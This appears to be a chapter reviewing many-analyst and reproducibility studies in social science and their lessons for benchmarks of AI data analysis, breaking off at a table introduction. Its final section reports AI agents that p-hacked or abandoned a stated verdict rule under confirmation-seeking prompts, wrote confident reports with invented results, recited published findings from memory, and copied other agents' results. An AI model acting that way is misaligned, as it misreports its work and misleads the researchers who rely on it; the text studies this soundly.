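The reproduction stage of the 73-team study left much less room for judgement than the test of the immigration hypothesis that followed. *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025) compares teams that had Brady and Finnigan's original code with teams that had only a written description. In another experiment, economists answered one question three times, with tighter instructions each time. Both experiments varied how much the analysts knew, so they help separate mistakes from choices that the instructions left open.

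### Eighty-five teams and a published result

Brady and Finnigan had used ISSP answers from 1996 and 2006 in 13 rich democracies to estimate how immigration affects support for social programs. They reported the effects as odds ratios and shared their data and code. Two of the organisers independently recomputed the results to two decimal places, one in the statistics program Stata and the other in R, so they knew that other people could reproduce the figures.

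The organisers randomly split 99 teams into two groups. Fifty teams received the article, its technical appendix and the Stata code. The other 49 received an anonymous account of the methods, which gave the direction and statistical significance of the effects but not their size. To disguise the study, the organisers also removed two of the six survey questions and the income variable. Teams had three weeks and used their usual software. Thirty-nine teams with the code and 46 without it submitted 3,695 odds ratios in total.

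Breznau and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. Under the looser measure, an estimate agrees with the original if it has the same sign and falls on the same side of the 5% significance threshold. Under the stricter one, which they describe as exact to the second decimal place, the odds ratio must be within 1% of the original, so roughly 1.19 to 1.21 for an original of 1.20.

| | With code | Without code |
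|---|---|---|
| Same sign and significance | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| The same, after corrections | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| Within 1% | 76.9% | 48.1% |
| The same, after corrections | 84.6% | about 56% |
| Teams with at least 95% of figures within 1% | 61.5% | 6.5% |

The corrected rows come from a second round of analysis, in which the organisers fixed obvious mistakes in the teams' code. They fixed a mistake only if they could tell what the team would have done had it noticed, and they did not correct any team that already matched more than 95% of the signs and significance levels. They made 14 corrections across 12 teams. The figure of about 56% is derived from the combined rate for both groups, which rose from 62.5% to 70.2%.

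Correcting mistakes raised exact agreement by almost 8 points in each group, so the gap between them stayed at about 29 points. The mistakes the organisers could repair therefore do not explain why teams without the code did worse. Other mistakes might, because the organisers found many more than they could repair without guessing at a team's intentions.

The gap does not depend on the strict 1% limit either. The average odds ratio was within 1% of the original for teams with the code and about 32% away for teams without it, although a few extreme results contributed to the 32% figure.

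However, the experiment probably overstates how much the code itself helped. Teams with the code also had the article, including every published number. A team that got 1.35 where the article has 1.12 knew to look for an error. Teams without the code could check only the direction and significance of their results, which may be why they did fairly well on those. Also, 11 of the 50 teams assigned to receive the code dropped out, compared with 3 of the other 49. If weaker teams were more likely to leave, the remaining teams with code would look better than the original 50.

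### Mistakes and missing descriptions

In the red-card study, two teams could get different odds ratios and both be right. That is hardly possible here, because the task was to find the result of applying one particular method to one particular dataset. A team might have good reasons to classify workers differently from Brady and Finnigan, but then it has not reproduced their study. Apart from small differences between software packages, a team that doesn't match the original result has made a mistake or worked from an incomplete description.

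The organisers read every team's code to find the causes.

| Cause | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 29 | Labelling the 1996 data as 2006 and the reverse |
| Difference in routine procedure | 62 | Counting people who help a family member at work as outside the labour force, not as part-time workers |
| Could be either | 22 | Treating people with the least education as missing |
| Missing code | 4 | Recoding data by mouse click and saving no record |
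| Different interpretation | 3 | Rescaling age when the description did not mention it |
| Doubtful knowledge of the method | 3 | Using Stata for the first time |

Some mistakes were simple. One team wrote a line of R code to convert the answers about jobs and copied it for the other five questions, but forgot to change the variable name. The code ran without an error message, but all six outcomes were copies of the jobs question.

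The procedural differences arose mostly when the teams prepared the data. Education and employment each had up to ten categories, which the teams had to combine into a few groups. Someone who started university but did not finish could count as having a secondary or a university education. Brady and Finnigan chose secondary, but the description did not say so. Teams also differed in when they removed people with missing answers. Some coded everyone not known to be in the labour force as outside it, which accidentally added people who had not answered.

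Breznau and colleagues classified the same line of code differently depending on what the team had received. When a team grouped education in its own way, they called the difference procedural if the team didn't have the original code. If the team had it, they put the difference in a category that could be either a mistake or a procedure, because the original rule was available but only in the code. The same distinction makes sense for a benchmark, because whether a choice is an error depends on whether the analyst could have found the rule.

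An unclear description does not excuse every choice, though. The description covered "all thirteen rich democratic welfare states with data for both waves". One team noticed that the organisers had supplied immigration figures for 17 countries, so it picked 13 of them at random. Breznau and colleagues classed this as a difference of interpretation, since they had not specified that "data" meant survey data. But the survey files cover exactly 13 countries in both years, so a careful analyst could have worked out the intended list, and no reading of the description calls for a random draw.

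Teams had the code, the article and the published numbers, but almost a quarter of their figures still fell outside the 1% range. Only 14 of the 39 teams got every figure within it. The misses were concentrated in certain teams, because one wrong recoding can affect dozens of odds ratios. Teams that found the task harder did worse, but statistical experience made no clear difference.

Other checks of published work suggest these rates are not unusually low. Breznau and colleagues cite one that reproduced only 52% of the numerical results in 168 finance studies. The 2026 article *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports a reproduction rate above 85% for claims in 110 articles, all from leading journals that require authors to share data and code.

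### Would a majority get it right?

Breznau and colleagues also calculated how many independent teams it would take for a majority to be correct at least 95% of the time. If each team is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 92.5%, the average rate for sign and significance across both groups, one team falls short of 95%, but three teams reach about 98%. If *p* is 48.1%, the rate of exact agreement without the code, three teams reach only 47%, slightly less than one team.

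The calculation assumes that teams make errors independently, but teams given the same incomplete description may well make the same guess, particularly if that guess is the usual way to group education in their field. A benchmark writer who checks a reference answer against the majority of analysts would need to know why the minority disagreed.

### One policy question, answered three times

In the other experiment, the analysts had no published result to aim for. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, asked 146 research teams how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) had changed the probability that Mexican-born people of Mexican ethnicity usually worked at least 35 hours a week in 2013–2016. DACA, a US immigration policy that began in 2012, gave some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children permission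 to work for two years at a time.

The participants worked in applied microeconomics, and 87% had doctorates. Each received authorship and, in most cases, $2,000 for finishing all three stages, regardless of the quality of the work. They used American Community Survey data from IPUMS, which distributes census and survey files in a standard format. One team misunderstood the task, so the results cover the other 145.

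In the first stage, the teams had the question, the eligibility rules and the survey years, but could choose their own design. In the second, Huntington-Klein and Portner told them which people to compare. The treated group was eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012. The comparison group was people aged 31 to 35 who met every other condition but were too old. Teams then had to estimate

effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

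where *T* is the share of the treated group working full time, *C* is the share of the comparison group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the policy. If full-time work rose from 60% to 67% in the treated group and from 65% to 68% in the comparison group, the effect would be 4 percentage points. Teams could still add control variables and choose a statistical model.

For the third stage, the organisers prepared the data themselves, so the teams only had to analyse it. The organisers selected the people, marked which group each person was in, dealt with missing values and simplified variables such as education.

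| | Free choice | Set design | Set design, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| IQR | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| IQR, with more weight on precise estimates | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median sample size | 179,960 | 25,414 | 17,382 |
| IQR of sample size | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |
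| Statistically significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Huntington-Klein and Portner had expected the estimates to draw closer at each stage, but the IQR grew in the second stage and shrank only when the teams received cleaned data. The standard deviation did not shrink, because a few extreme estimates dominate it. Even in the third stage, the estimates ranged from −81 to 65 points. None of the planned tests found a significant change in the variance of the estimates, so the fall in the IQR is only suggestive.

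### Why the set design did not narrow the estimates

The instructions had a large effect on sample sizes in the second stage. In the first stage, some teams had compared eligible people with almost everyone else in the survey. Once the organisers defined the comparison group, the IQR of sample sizes fell by 90%. The samples still differed, although they should then have been nearly identical. The organisers' own file has 17,382 people. It leaves out 2012, and adding a year of average size would bring it to about 19,100, but more than half the teams had at least 25,000.

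Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute the wider spread mainly to teams that did not follow the instructions exactly. In the second stage, the estimates formed two clusters, one near the typical result of the first stage and a higher one near the typical result of the third. Teams that followed the definition of the treated group exactly were more likely to be in the higher cluster.

Partial compliance can widen the spread of estimates. In a hypothetical example, eight teams find effects between 2 and 3 points. New instructions lead four of them to effects between 5 and 6, while the other four apply the instructions wrongly and their estimates don't change. The range grows from 1 point to 4, although the four teams that followed the instructions agree as closely as before.

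Smaller samples may also have contributed. The median standard error doubled from 0.7 points in the first stage to 1.4 in the second. With fewer people in the data, including or excluding a few hundred can change the estimate more. Huntington-Klein and Portner acknowledge that the definition of the treated group does not account for everything the teams did.

Auspurg and Brüderl had argued that unclear questions cause much of the disagreement in many-analyst studies, and the second stage partly tested this idea. The result does not refute their argument, because many teams did not answer the more precise question as stated. But it shows that a precise question is not enough if analysts do not follow it accurately.

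The median estimates are also hard to compare between stages. The first question covered everyone eligible for DACA, while the second covered only those aged 26 to 30, so the new instructions changed the estimand as well as the method. Every team also completed the stages in the same order, and no control group repeated the first task, so practice could have influenced the later results. The experiment is weaker in this respect than the one on reproduction, which assigned the instructions at random.

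### How well the teams followed the rules

Huntington-Klein and Portner identified the sample definitions from the teams' code rather than from the teams' own accounts. The table gives the share of teams that applied each rule as written when they defined the treated group.

| Rule | Free choice | Set design |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican ethnicity | 76% | 78% |
| Born in Mexico | 77% | 80% |
| Not a citizen | 81% | 81% |
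| Arrived before age 16 | 72% | 77% |
| Age in June 2012, using quarter of birth | 81% | 81% |
| Finished high school or served in the military | 2% | 74% |

The last rule is part of DACA, but the organisers mistakenly left it out of the first set of instructions. Hardly any teams applied the full rule until the instructions included it, and then three quarters did. The organisers were therefore at fault when teams ignored education in the first stage, but doing so in the second stage was an analyst error.

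The second stage brought little improvement on the other rules, probably because the teams had already seen them. Most teams followed any given rule, but few followed all of them. If 80% of teams apply each of six rules and their lapses are unrelated, only 26% will apply all six. The actual share is somewhat uncertain because the study's text gives it as 20–25%, while its breakdown by field of research adds up to 47 of 145 teams, or 32%.

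An analyst who doesn't follow a stated rule has made an error, even if the analysis would be reasonable for another question. In the second stage, 21 teams included people who had arrived at age 16, although the rule required arrival before the sixteenth birthday. Their median estimate was 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 for teams that applied the rule correctly. The teams also differed in other ways, so this error may not have caused the whole gap. Four teams' code selected people who had *not* served in the military. In the IPUMS file, 1 means not a veteran and 2 means a veteran, and these teams had probably assumed the opposite.

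Some departures are harder to call errors. DACA required people to have lived in the United States since June 15, 2007, but the survey gives only the year of arrival, so no team could apply the rule exactly. In the second stage, 44 teams accepted people who had arrived before 2007, and 58 also accepted those who had arrived during 2007. Their median estimates were 2.8 and 3.4 points, respectively. Both choices are defensible, so a strict count of teams that "matched" the definition may class some sound choices as failures. The organisers allowed for this with citizenship, where they accepted two definitions as justifiable.

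### What remained with the same file

In the third stage, every team had the same people in the same groups. Most sample sizes differed by at most 3, the number of people with no recorded education. The middle half of the estimates still ran from 3.1 to 5.8 points. If a benchmark used the median of 5.0 points as its reference answer, LongDA's minimum tolerance of 1 would accept estimates from 4.0 to 6.0 and reject those of at least a quarter of the teams.

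The remaining differences came from the analysis itself, including the control variables. Across all three stages, the 435 submissions used 333 different sets of controls, but the choice of controls had only a modest effect on the average estimate. How a team entered a control seems to have mattered more. Estimates averaged 5.8 points in submissions that treated the effect of age as a straight line, compared with 2.4 in those that allowed each age its own effect. But the first group's estimates were far more scattered, so a few extreme results may explain much of the gap.

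Huntington-Klein and Portner randomly assigned two thirds of the researchers to review each other's work after each stage. Peer review had no consistent effect on how closely the teams' estimates agreed, though fewer than 30 researchers chose to revise their work at any stage. A team's estimates in the first and third stages were also almost uncorrelated (0.02).

Only a quarter of the submissions used the survey weights, although IPUMS recommends them. Economists disagree about whether a regression like this one needs weights, so leaving them out may be defensible here, though it usually isn't in a descriptive query.

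The third stage also included a simple descriptive question, and the answers varied widely. The organisers asked each team how many people in its analysis were treated, and told teams not to count people surveyed before the policy began. A quarter of the 129 answers were 5,149 or lower, and at least a quarter were exactly 11,382. According to Huntington-Klein and Portner, many researchers had counted people from the earlier years anyway. The question required no statistical model, and the group was already marked in the file. The instruction may have been easy to miss, because "treated group" normally includes the same kind of people before and after the policy.

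### Instructions, code and cleaned data

In both experiments, much of the disagreement arose before anyone fitted a model. Teams grouped education differently, misread codes, or included people whom the rules excluded. Calculating a simple percentage requires the same kind of work, so these findings apply to descriptive queries better than the disputes about control variables do. But a single percentage usually involves fewer steps, so there should be fewer chances to make a mistake.

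A fuller question helps most when a rule is missing, as the education requirement shows, and less when analysts already have the rule but apply it wrongly. The cleaned file removed both problems and cut the IQR of the estimates by more than a third compared with the second stage. The cause of this improvement is unclear, because the file prevented outright mistakes, such as selecting non-veterans, and also removed defensible choices, such as how to treat people who arrived in 2007.

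The original code played a similar role in the reproduction experiment, since it recorded decisions that the article did not mention. It left more room for mistakes than a cleaned file, because the teams still had to read it and write their own version. Among teams that had the code, those using Stata were more likely to reproduce the results.

Supplying a cleaned file would make a benchmark fairer, but the benchmark would no longer test whether an AI system can prepare survey data. One alternative is to leave the preparation to the system and ask it to report its sample size along with its answer. In the DACA task, a sample of 25,414 would have shown that the system had not used the intended groups, even if its estimate was close to 5 points. A sample of the right size with an estimate of 3 points would have been a reason to check the statistical model.

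## One hundred published claims reanalysed

Each many-analyst study so far relied on a single question, and its organisers may have picked one that leaves analysts an unusual number of choices. If so, most published research could be more stable than the red-card and immigration results suggest. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave each claim to at least five analysts. 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses.

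The project resembles a benchmark, because every claim already had a published result that can serve as a reference answer.

### From 600 articles to 100 claims

The studies came from SCORE, a US government-funded programme on the credibility of published research. SCORE researchers drew a random sample of 600 articles, stratified by journal and year, from 62 journals in economics, psychology, political science, education and other fields. The articles dated from 2009 to 2018. Aczel and colleagues worked through these articles until they had 100 studies with usable data and a claim that they could link to one statistical test.

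The organisers worded the claims as general ideas rather than as statistical instructions. One claim is that earlier violent conflict increases "the salience of the proliferation threat". To test it, an analyst has to decide which conflicts count, how to measure salience, and which countries and years to include. The organisers also removed rhetorical words, so that "dramatically increased" became "increased".

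The analysts were volunteers with experience in statistics, who chose studies close to their own expertise and worked alone. Most received $100 for each reanalysis. They had the data, the claim and the original article.

Each analyst did two tasks in a fixed order. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to state one conclusion about the claim. In the second, they had to report a single statistical result, which the organisers would compare with the published one. When an article contained several results for the same claim, such as one regression with exclusions and one without, the organisers picked one and gave instructions to match, for example to exclude nobody. They never told analysts which statistical method to use.

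### Cohen's *d* and the tolerance

The studies measured their outcomes in different units, so Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's *d* wherever they could. For two groups, this is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the group averages, and *s* is the standard deviation within the groups. If one group rates its life satisfaction at 6.5 on average and another at 6.0, and the standard deviation is 2 points, *d* is 0.25.

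Before the project began, the organisers decided to treat two results as the same if their values of *d* differed by no more than 0.05. In the life-satisfaction example, any difference between 0.4 and 0.6 points would count as the same result.

Many analysts reported a test statistic instead of two averages, and converting it to an effect size, *d*, can make equivalent analyses look different. For two groups of equal size, a common approximation is *d* ≈ 2*t*/√*n*, where *t* is the difference divided by its standard error and *n* is the number of observations. Suppose 400 people each answer four questions, and a person's answers are unrelated to one another. One analyst treats the 1,600 answers separately, and another averages each person's four answers. Both can find the same difference in points and a *t* of 4. But *d* is about 0.2 in the first analysis and 0.4 in the second, because averages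 vary less between people than single answers do.

Aczel and colleagues warn that such conversions rest on assumptions that do not always hold. They could not convert every result, and they had no original effect size for five of the studies, which left 396 reanalyses to compare with a published effect.

### Four ways to mark the same analysts

If the published results were a benchmark's reference answers, the analysts' accuracy would depend heavily on the marking rule.

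| Marking rule | Reanalyses accepted | Claims with every reanalysis accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same test statistic | At most about 34% | Not reported |
| *d* within 0.05 | 34% | 5% |
| *d* within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

Aczel and colleagues do not report how many analysts reproduced the original test statistic exactly. They found that the analysts reported different statistics in 81% of the studies. An exact match would normally also mean the same effect size, so the pass rate for exact matching could hardly exceed the 34% for the narrow band. Exact matching would also reject equivalent analyses that report different test statistics. With two groups, a standard *t*-test with a result of 2 and an *F*-test with a result of 4 are the same test, because *F* is the square of *t*.

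The median effect was 0.43 in the original studies and 0.35 in the reanalyses. If a single study had these results, its reanalysis would fail the narrow rule, which accepts 0.38 to 0.48, but pass the wide one, which accepts 0.23 to 0.63. With a large enough sample, the reanalysis would also support the original conclusion that the effect exists, even though its estimate is almost a fifth smaller.

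The wide band is too generous for small effects. If the original *d* is 0.10, the band runs from −0.10 to 0.30 and includes effects in the opposite direction. A tolerance set as a percentage of the original effect avoids this. However, when Aczel and colleagues tried tolerances from 5% to 20%, the share of studies in which every reanalysis matched hardly changed.

The pass rates also depend on how results that cannot be compared are treated. LongDA counts an answer in an unusable form as a failure. If the organisers had done the same, the pass rates across all 504 reanalyses would have been 27% for the narrow band and 44% for the wide one. That would have been unfair to many analysts, since some comparisons failed because the original article lacked the necessary information.

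Marking by conclusion produces the highest score, partly because the rule is easy to satisfy. SCORE selected only claims with a statistically significant result in the article, so the reference answer was always that the data support the claim. An AI system that answered "yes" every time would score 100% without analysing any data. A benchmark that marks conclusions would need to include claims that the data do not support.

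The 74% is also not strictly comparable with the other rates, because the conclusions come from the unrestricted first task and the effect sizes from the second, which added instructions. Many estimates were far apart even with those instructions. The organisers did not collect a matching set of single effect sizes in the first task, so the project cannot show whether the instructions brought the estimates closer together.

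### Which claims held up

Of the 504 reanalyses, 371 supported the original claim, 122 showed no effect or were inconclusive, and only 11 showed an effect in the opposite direction. As in the immigration study, a "no effect" result may mean only that the analyst found the evidence too weak.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion. This sounds low next to the 74% rate for individual reanalyses, but unanimity is a demanding standard. If each of five analysts independently had a 73.6% chance of agreeing, all five would agree on only about 22% of claims:

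0.736⁵ ≈ 0.22

The actual figure, 34%, is higher, which suggests that the disagreement was concentrated in certain claims. There were also more claims with low support than independent chances would have produced. Half or fewer of the analysts supported the original conclusion on 20 claims, compared with an expected 12 or so. Only some published claims are therefore safe to use in a benchmark, and the average rate does not show which ones.

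Whether a study was experimental or observational made some difference. Researchers assign people to conditions in an experiment, while in an observational study they analyse differences that arose without their intervention.

| | Experimental | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| *d* within 0.05 of the original | 44% | 28% |
| Same conclusion | 82% | 69% |
| All analysts reached the original conclusion | 47% | 27% |

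Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave analysts fewer choices, because researchers control how the data are generated and collect fewer variables. Random assignment also makes the groups comparable on average, so comparing two averages is often enough. An analyst with observational data usually has to choose control variables, and that choice caused much trouble in the red-card study.

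The evidence for a difference between the 36 experimental and 64 observational studies is moderate. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap in the last row runs from about 1 to 40 points. The two types of study may also differ in other ways, such as the complexity of their data files. Even among the experiments, more than half of the effect sizes fell outside the narrow band.

Survey data are mostly observational, but the 28% figure can't be used to predict results for descriptive queries, because the selection rules allowed only claims based on a hypothesis test.

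### Did the analysts make mistakes?

Other researchers judged whether the scientific community would consider the choices in each reanalysis appropriate, and whether the conclusion followed from the results. Analysts had to pass this evaluation to become authors of the article.

The evaluators read a description of each analysis along with its sample size, test statistic and effect size, but they did not check the code. They could spot gross errors, such as an implausible sample size, but probably not a script that miscoded one category of education. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that the analysts' choices were acceptable than that their code was correct. Umeå University's *Same data, different answer?* (2026) quotes one of the analysts, Marcus Kubsch, who as a doctoral student had found a bug in a script that was inflating effect sizes. Someone reading only the written method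 would have had little chance of noticing that bug.

Among analyses that the evaluators rated acceptable and of high quality, 73% reached the original conclusion, compared with 84% of those they rated acceptable and of medium quality. If mistakes caused most of the disagreement, one might expect the best-rated analyses to agree with the original most often. But this comparison covers only 99 reanalyses, because Aczel and colleagues limited it to cases where there was more than one evaluator and the evaluators fully agreed. Only 25 were in the medium group, so the 11-point gap could easily be chance.

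Agreement with the original is also a poor measure of quality when the original may be flawed, because a skilled analyst who notices a problem in the published method would have good reason to disagree. Testing whether better analysts give more consistent answers would require comparing them with each other, as the reanalysis of the red-card ratings did.

The analysts rated their own statistical expertise from 1 to 10, and these ratings showed no clear relationship with their results. Most rated themselves near the top, however, so there were few beginners to compare them with. The number of observations made no visible difference either, which is unsurprising because analysts still have to choose which variable to use, however many respondents there are.

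These results do not distinguish analyst error from analyst discretion. Aczel and colleagues accept that weaknesses in the reanalyses may explain some of the discrepancies, and that the original analyses may also have weaknesses. They do not know whether their checks were stricter or looser than the journals' peer review. They consider the vague wording of the claims a plausible cause of the discrepancies, but could not test how much it contributed.

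### The influence of the original article

These analysts had the whole original article, whereas participants in the red-card study had no published answer to consult. The organisers considered hiding the original method but decided against it because many articles mix theory with details of the analysis, and removing those details might also remove information that analysts needed to understand the claim.

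The article could have led analysts to use the original method, which would make the agreement rates too high. It could also have led some to do something different, since researchers like to report something new. Aczel and colleagues mention both possibilities but cannot measure either.

About 8% of the reanalyses were by analysts who already knew the study. They reached the original conclusion in 83% of cases, compared with 73% for everyone else, but their effect sizes were hardly more likely to fall within the narrow band (37% compared with 34%). These figures are weak evidence of the article's influence, because the other analysts could read it too.

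The reanalyses also tended to produce smaller effects. With extreme values excluded, the mean *d* was 0.73 in the original studies and 0.49 in the reanalyses. The organisers suggest that the original authors may have favoured large effects, the new analysts may have favoured small ones, or both.

Selection alone could produce such a gap. Suppose three defensible analyses of a dataset give effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and only the last is statistically significant. Each original author picks one of the three at random, but only a result of 0.3 qualifies for the sample. New analysts who also pick at random will find 0.2 on average. The published effect is therefore 50% higher than the average reanalysis, even though no one favoured a large effect.

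Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method in advance, to reduce this gap but not the spread between analysts. A researcher who commits to one of three defensible methods has still not shown what results the other two would give.

### Studies that could not be reproduced

The organisers left out any study that had failed an earlier reproduction check. Of the 100 studies they kept, 91 had passed such a check and 9 had never been checked. The project's published results are therefore better reference answers than a random selection of published results would be.

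*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider SCORE sample of 600 articles. The original authors' data were available for only 24% of them. Reproducers could test 145 articles, some with data rebuilt from the original sources. They counted a result as approximately reproduced if every figure they checked, such as the sample size and the effect, was within 15% of the published one, or within 0.05 for *p*-values.

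| Materials | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Source data only | 11% | 38% |
| All tested articles | 53% | 72% |

The source-data row is closest to LongDA's task. Reproducers had to prepare the files and write new code, as LongDA's agents do, though they also had the article's description of the method, which the agents lack. Federal survey files usually come with better documentation, and most LongDA figures need simpler calculations, so reproduction should fail much less often there. Still, the results are a reason to recompute a reference answer from the supplied files before marking other answers against it.

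Miske and colleagues stress that a failed reproduction does not mean the finding is wrong. The available data may differ from the version the authors used, the article may omit a step, or the reproducer may have made a mistake.

### Errors behind published figures

A successful reproduction does not make a finding right either, because the original code may contain a mistake. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* estimates how common such mistakes are, using 110 articles. The Institute for Replication, which organises reanalyses of published studies, had teams rerun the original code and look for errors in it. They found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting trivial faults such as missing software packages.

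Some errors were serious. The data in some studies contained large numbers of duplicated observations, and in others the authors had mislabelled the main treatment variable for many or all observations. Other studies used a different model from the one in the article. Not every error changed a conclusion, so the 25% is the share of studies with an error, not the share of published figures that are wrong.

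The true share of studies with errors is probably higher, because the teams may have missed some and often could not look for others. Only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that prepared it, and many mistakes happen in data preparation, as the reproduction of Brady and Finnigan's study showed. The sample was not random, but only 3.6% of the teams had chosen an article because they doubted its results.

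The teams also changed parts of the analysis to see whether the results held. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The median effect size was 99% of the published value. These results agreed with the published ones much more closely than those of Aczel and colleagues did, probably in part because the teams started from the authors' code and altered particular choices, whereas Aczel's analysts could build their own analysis.

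Experience mattered more here. Most of the six groups that separately analysed the results found that teams with more coding experience reported less robust findings. The article interprets this as a sign that experienced people are better at detecting weak results. Experienced teams may also have chosen tougher tests, since each team decided which checks to run. Either way, the lack of an expertise effect in Aczel's project does not show that skill is irrelevant to finding errors.

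These error rates do not apply directly to LongDA, whose reference answers come from government agencies with their own review procedures. But they are a reason for a benchmark writer to check a stored figure by writing new code from the description of the analysis. Rerunning the publisher's code is a weaker test, because it can confirm that someone copied the figure correctly but will repeat any mistake in the code. In the 23 cases where the institute's teams rewrote an analysis in different software, they found major differences in 3 and minor differences in 10.

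## AI analysts given one dataset

An AI agent can rewrite an analysis from scratch in about an hour, while a person needs days. Researchers can therefore repeat a many-analyst study with thousands of agents, change the instructions, and read the code behind every result. Several groups did this in 2026 to test whether agents disagree as people do. Their results help separate differences caused by errors from those caused by judgment calls.

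### One coefficient and 4,946 runs

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis to test. The datasets were the football records from the red-card study, data from a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters. The ANES hypothesis was that people who watch more national television news have policy views that better match the label they give themselves, such as liberal or conservative.

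The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The five prompts ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to a demand for evidence supporting it. Each agent prepared the data, chose a method, wrote code and a report, and decided whether the data supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor screened the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%).

Bertran and colleagues told the agents which quantity to report. For ANES, this was a standardized regression coefficient, meaning how many standard deviations the mismatch between label and views changes when news viewing rises by one standard deviation. Even among the runs that passed, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in the number of control variables, the regression method, how they calculated standard errors and how they pooled election years. Standard errors affect only the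 confidence interval and the verdict, so the spread in the estimates must come from other choices.

Some of those choices change the estimand, even though the instructions named the coefficient. Suppose that people in an early election survey watched a lot of television news and had a large mismatch, and that people in a later survey watched less and had a smaller mismatch. Within each survey, viewing and mismatch are unrelated. An agent that pools the two surveys without adjusting for year finds that heavy viewers have a larger mismatch, while an agent that compares people within the same year finds no relationship, and both have reported the coefficient they were asked for. The ANES result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that analysts disagree even when the quantity is fully specified.

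The programming trial is a cleaner test because random assignment determines which tasks to compare. Agents still reached opposite conclusions, partly because some removed unusually long or short completion times as outliers.

In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original figure. The remaining differences came from choices that the team had not reported.

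### Prompts that ask for a particular answer

Among the runs that passed the audit, support for the hypothesis depended heavily on the prompt. The gap in support between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking prompts was 34 percentage points for ANES and 66 for the programming trial.

The sceptical prompt only described the hypothesis as implausible, whereas the confirmation-seeking prompts instructed agents to search many specifications, prefer methods that gave smaller *p*-values, and present the most favourable result as the main one. The strongest version also required the agent to reach this goal by any means.

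With ANES, sceptical agents mostly used survey weights, while agents under the strongest prompt tended to leave them out and fit simpler models. With the football data, sceptical agents more often allowed for the fact that the same player appears in many rows, which usually gives larger standard errors. As in the DACA study, an unweighted regression can be defensible. But an agent that tries both and reports whichever supports the hypothesis has made the *p*-value misleading, even if the reported model would be fine on its own. If there is no effect and an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is

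1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Specifications that use the same data are not independent, so the true chance is usually lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Prompts can also change the verdict while barely changing the estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration task from the 73-team study to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times. When they told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, and the share rose because it stopped applying a stated rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant.

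A prompt that gave the agents a political view had less effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to work as researchers opposed to immigration, the agents changed their methods, but their average estimates and verdicts stayed about the same.

### What the auditor can certify

The 67% pass rate is an average over all five prompts, from the February 24, 2026 version of the paper by Bertran and colleagues. With the neutral prompt, 77% of runs passed. The table shows the share of runs that the auditor rejected.

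| Model | Neutral prompt | Strongest confirmation-seeking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% |

Many of the rejected runs contained plain errors. Among the Qwen models' failures, 42% involved the wrong variable and 38% an unfinished report. These are failures of the agent and are little evidence of how much room the question left for different analyses.

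The auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, to check whether the agent had done the analysis it described. This check matters because in early tests some agents could not open the data file and wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recited the published findings of the red-card study from memory. The auditor also checked that each report gave the required estimate, confidence interval, *p*-value and verdict.

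The auditor could not certify that an analysis was right, because it scored things like the use of survey weights and the choice of method without a correct answer to compare them with. It also missed some simple mistakes. In just under 1% of analyses, the agent had confused the direction of the hypothesis, and Bertran and colleagues had to correct the verdict with a separate program. Two of the researchers read a sample of runs and found no major disagreements with the auditor, which is reassuring about serious faults but less so about subtle ones.

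The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts and had the highest pass rate. It may have been the best analyst, but a model may also be more likely to pass analyses that make the choices it would make itself. An auditor from another developer would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### 150 agents and the meaning of "volume"

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, show more directly how one undefined word can lead competent analysts to different answers. Their pilot used financial rather than survey data, covering every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They asked 150 Claude agents to estimate the average yearly change in six features of the market, such as trading volume. They isolated the agents from one another because, in trial runs without isolation, some had found and copied other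 agents' results.

The table gives the results in percent per year. The last column shows the IQR among agents that made the same choice on the point named beside it.

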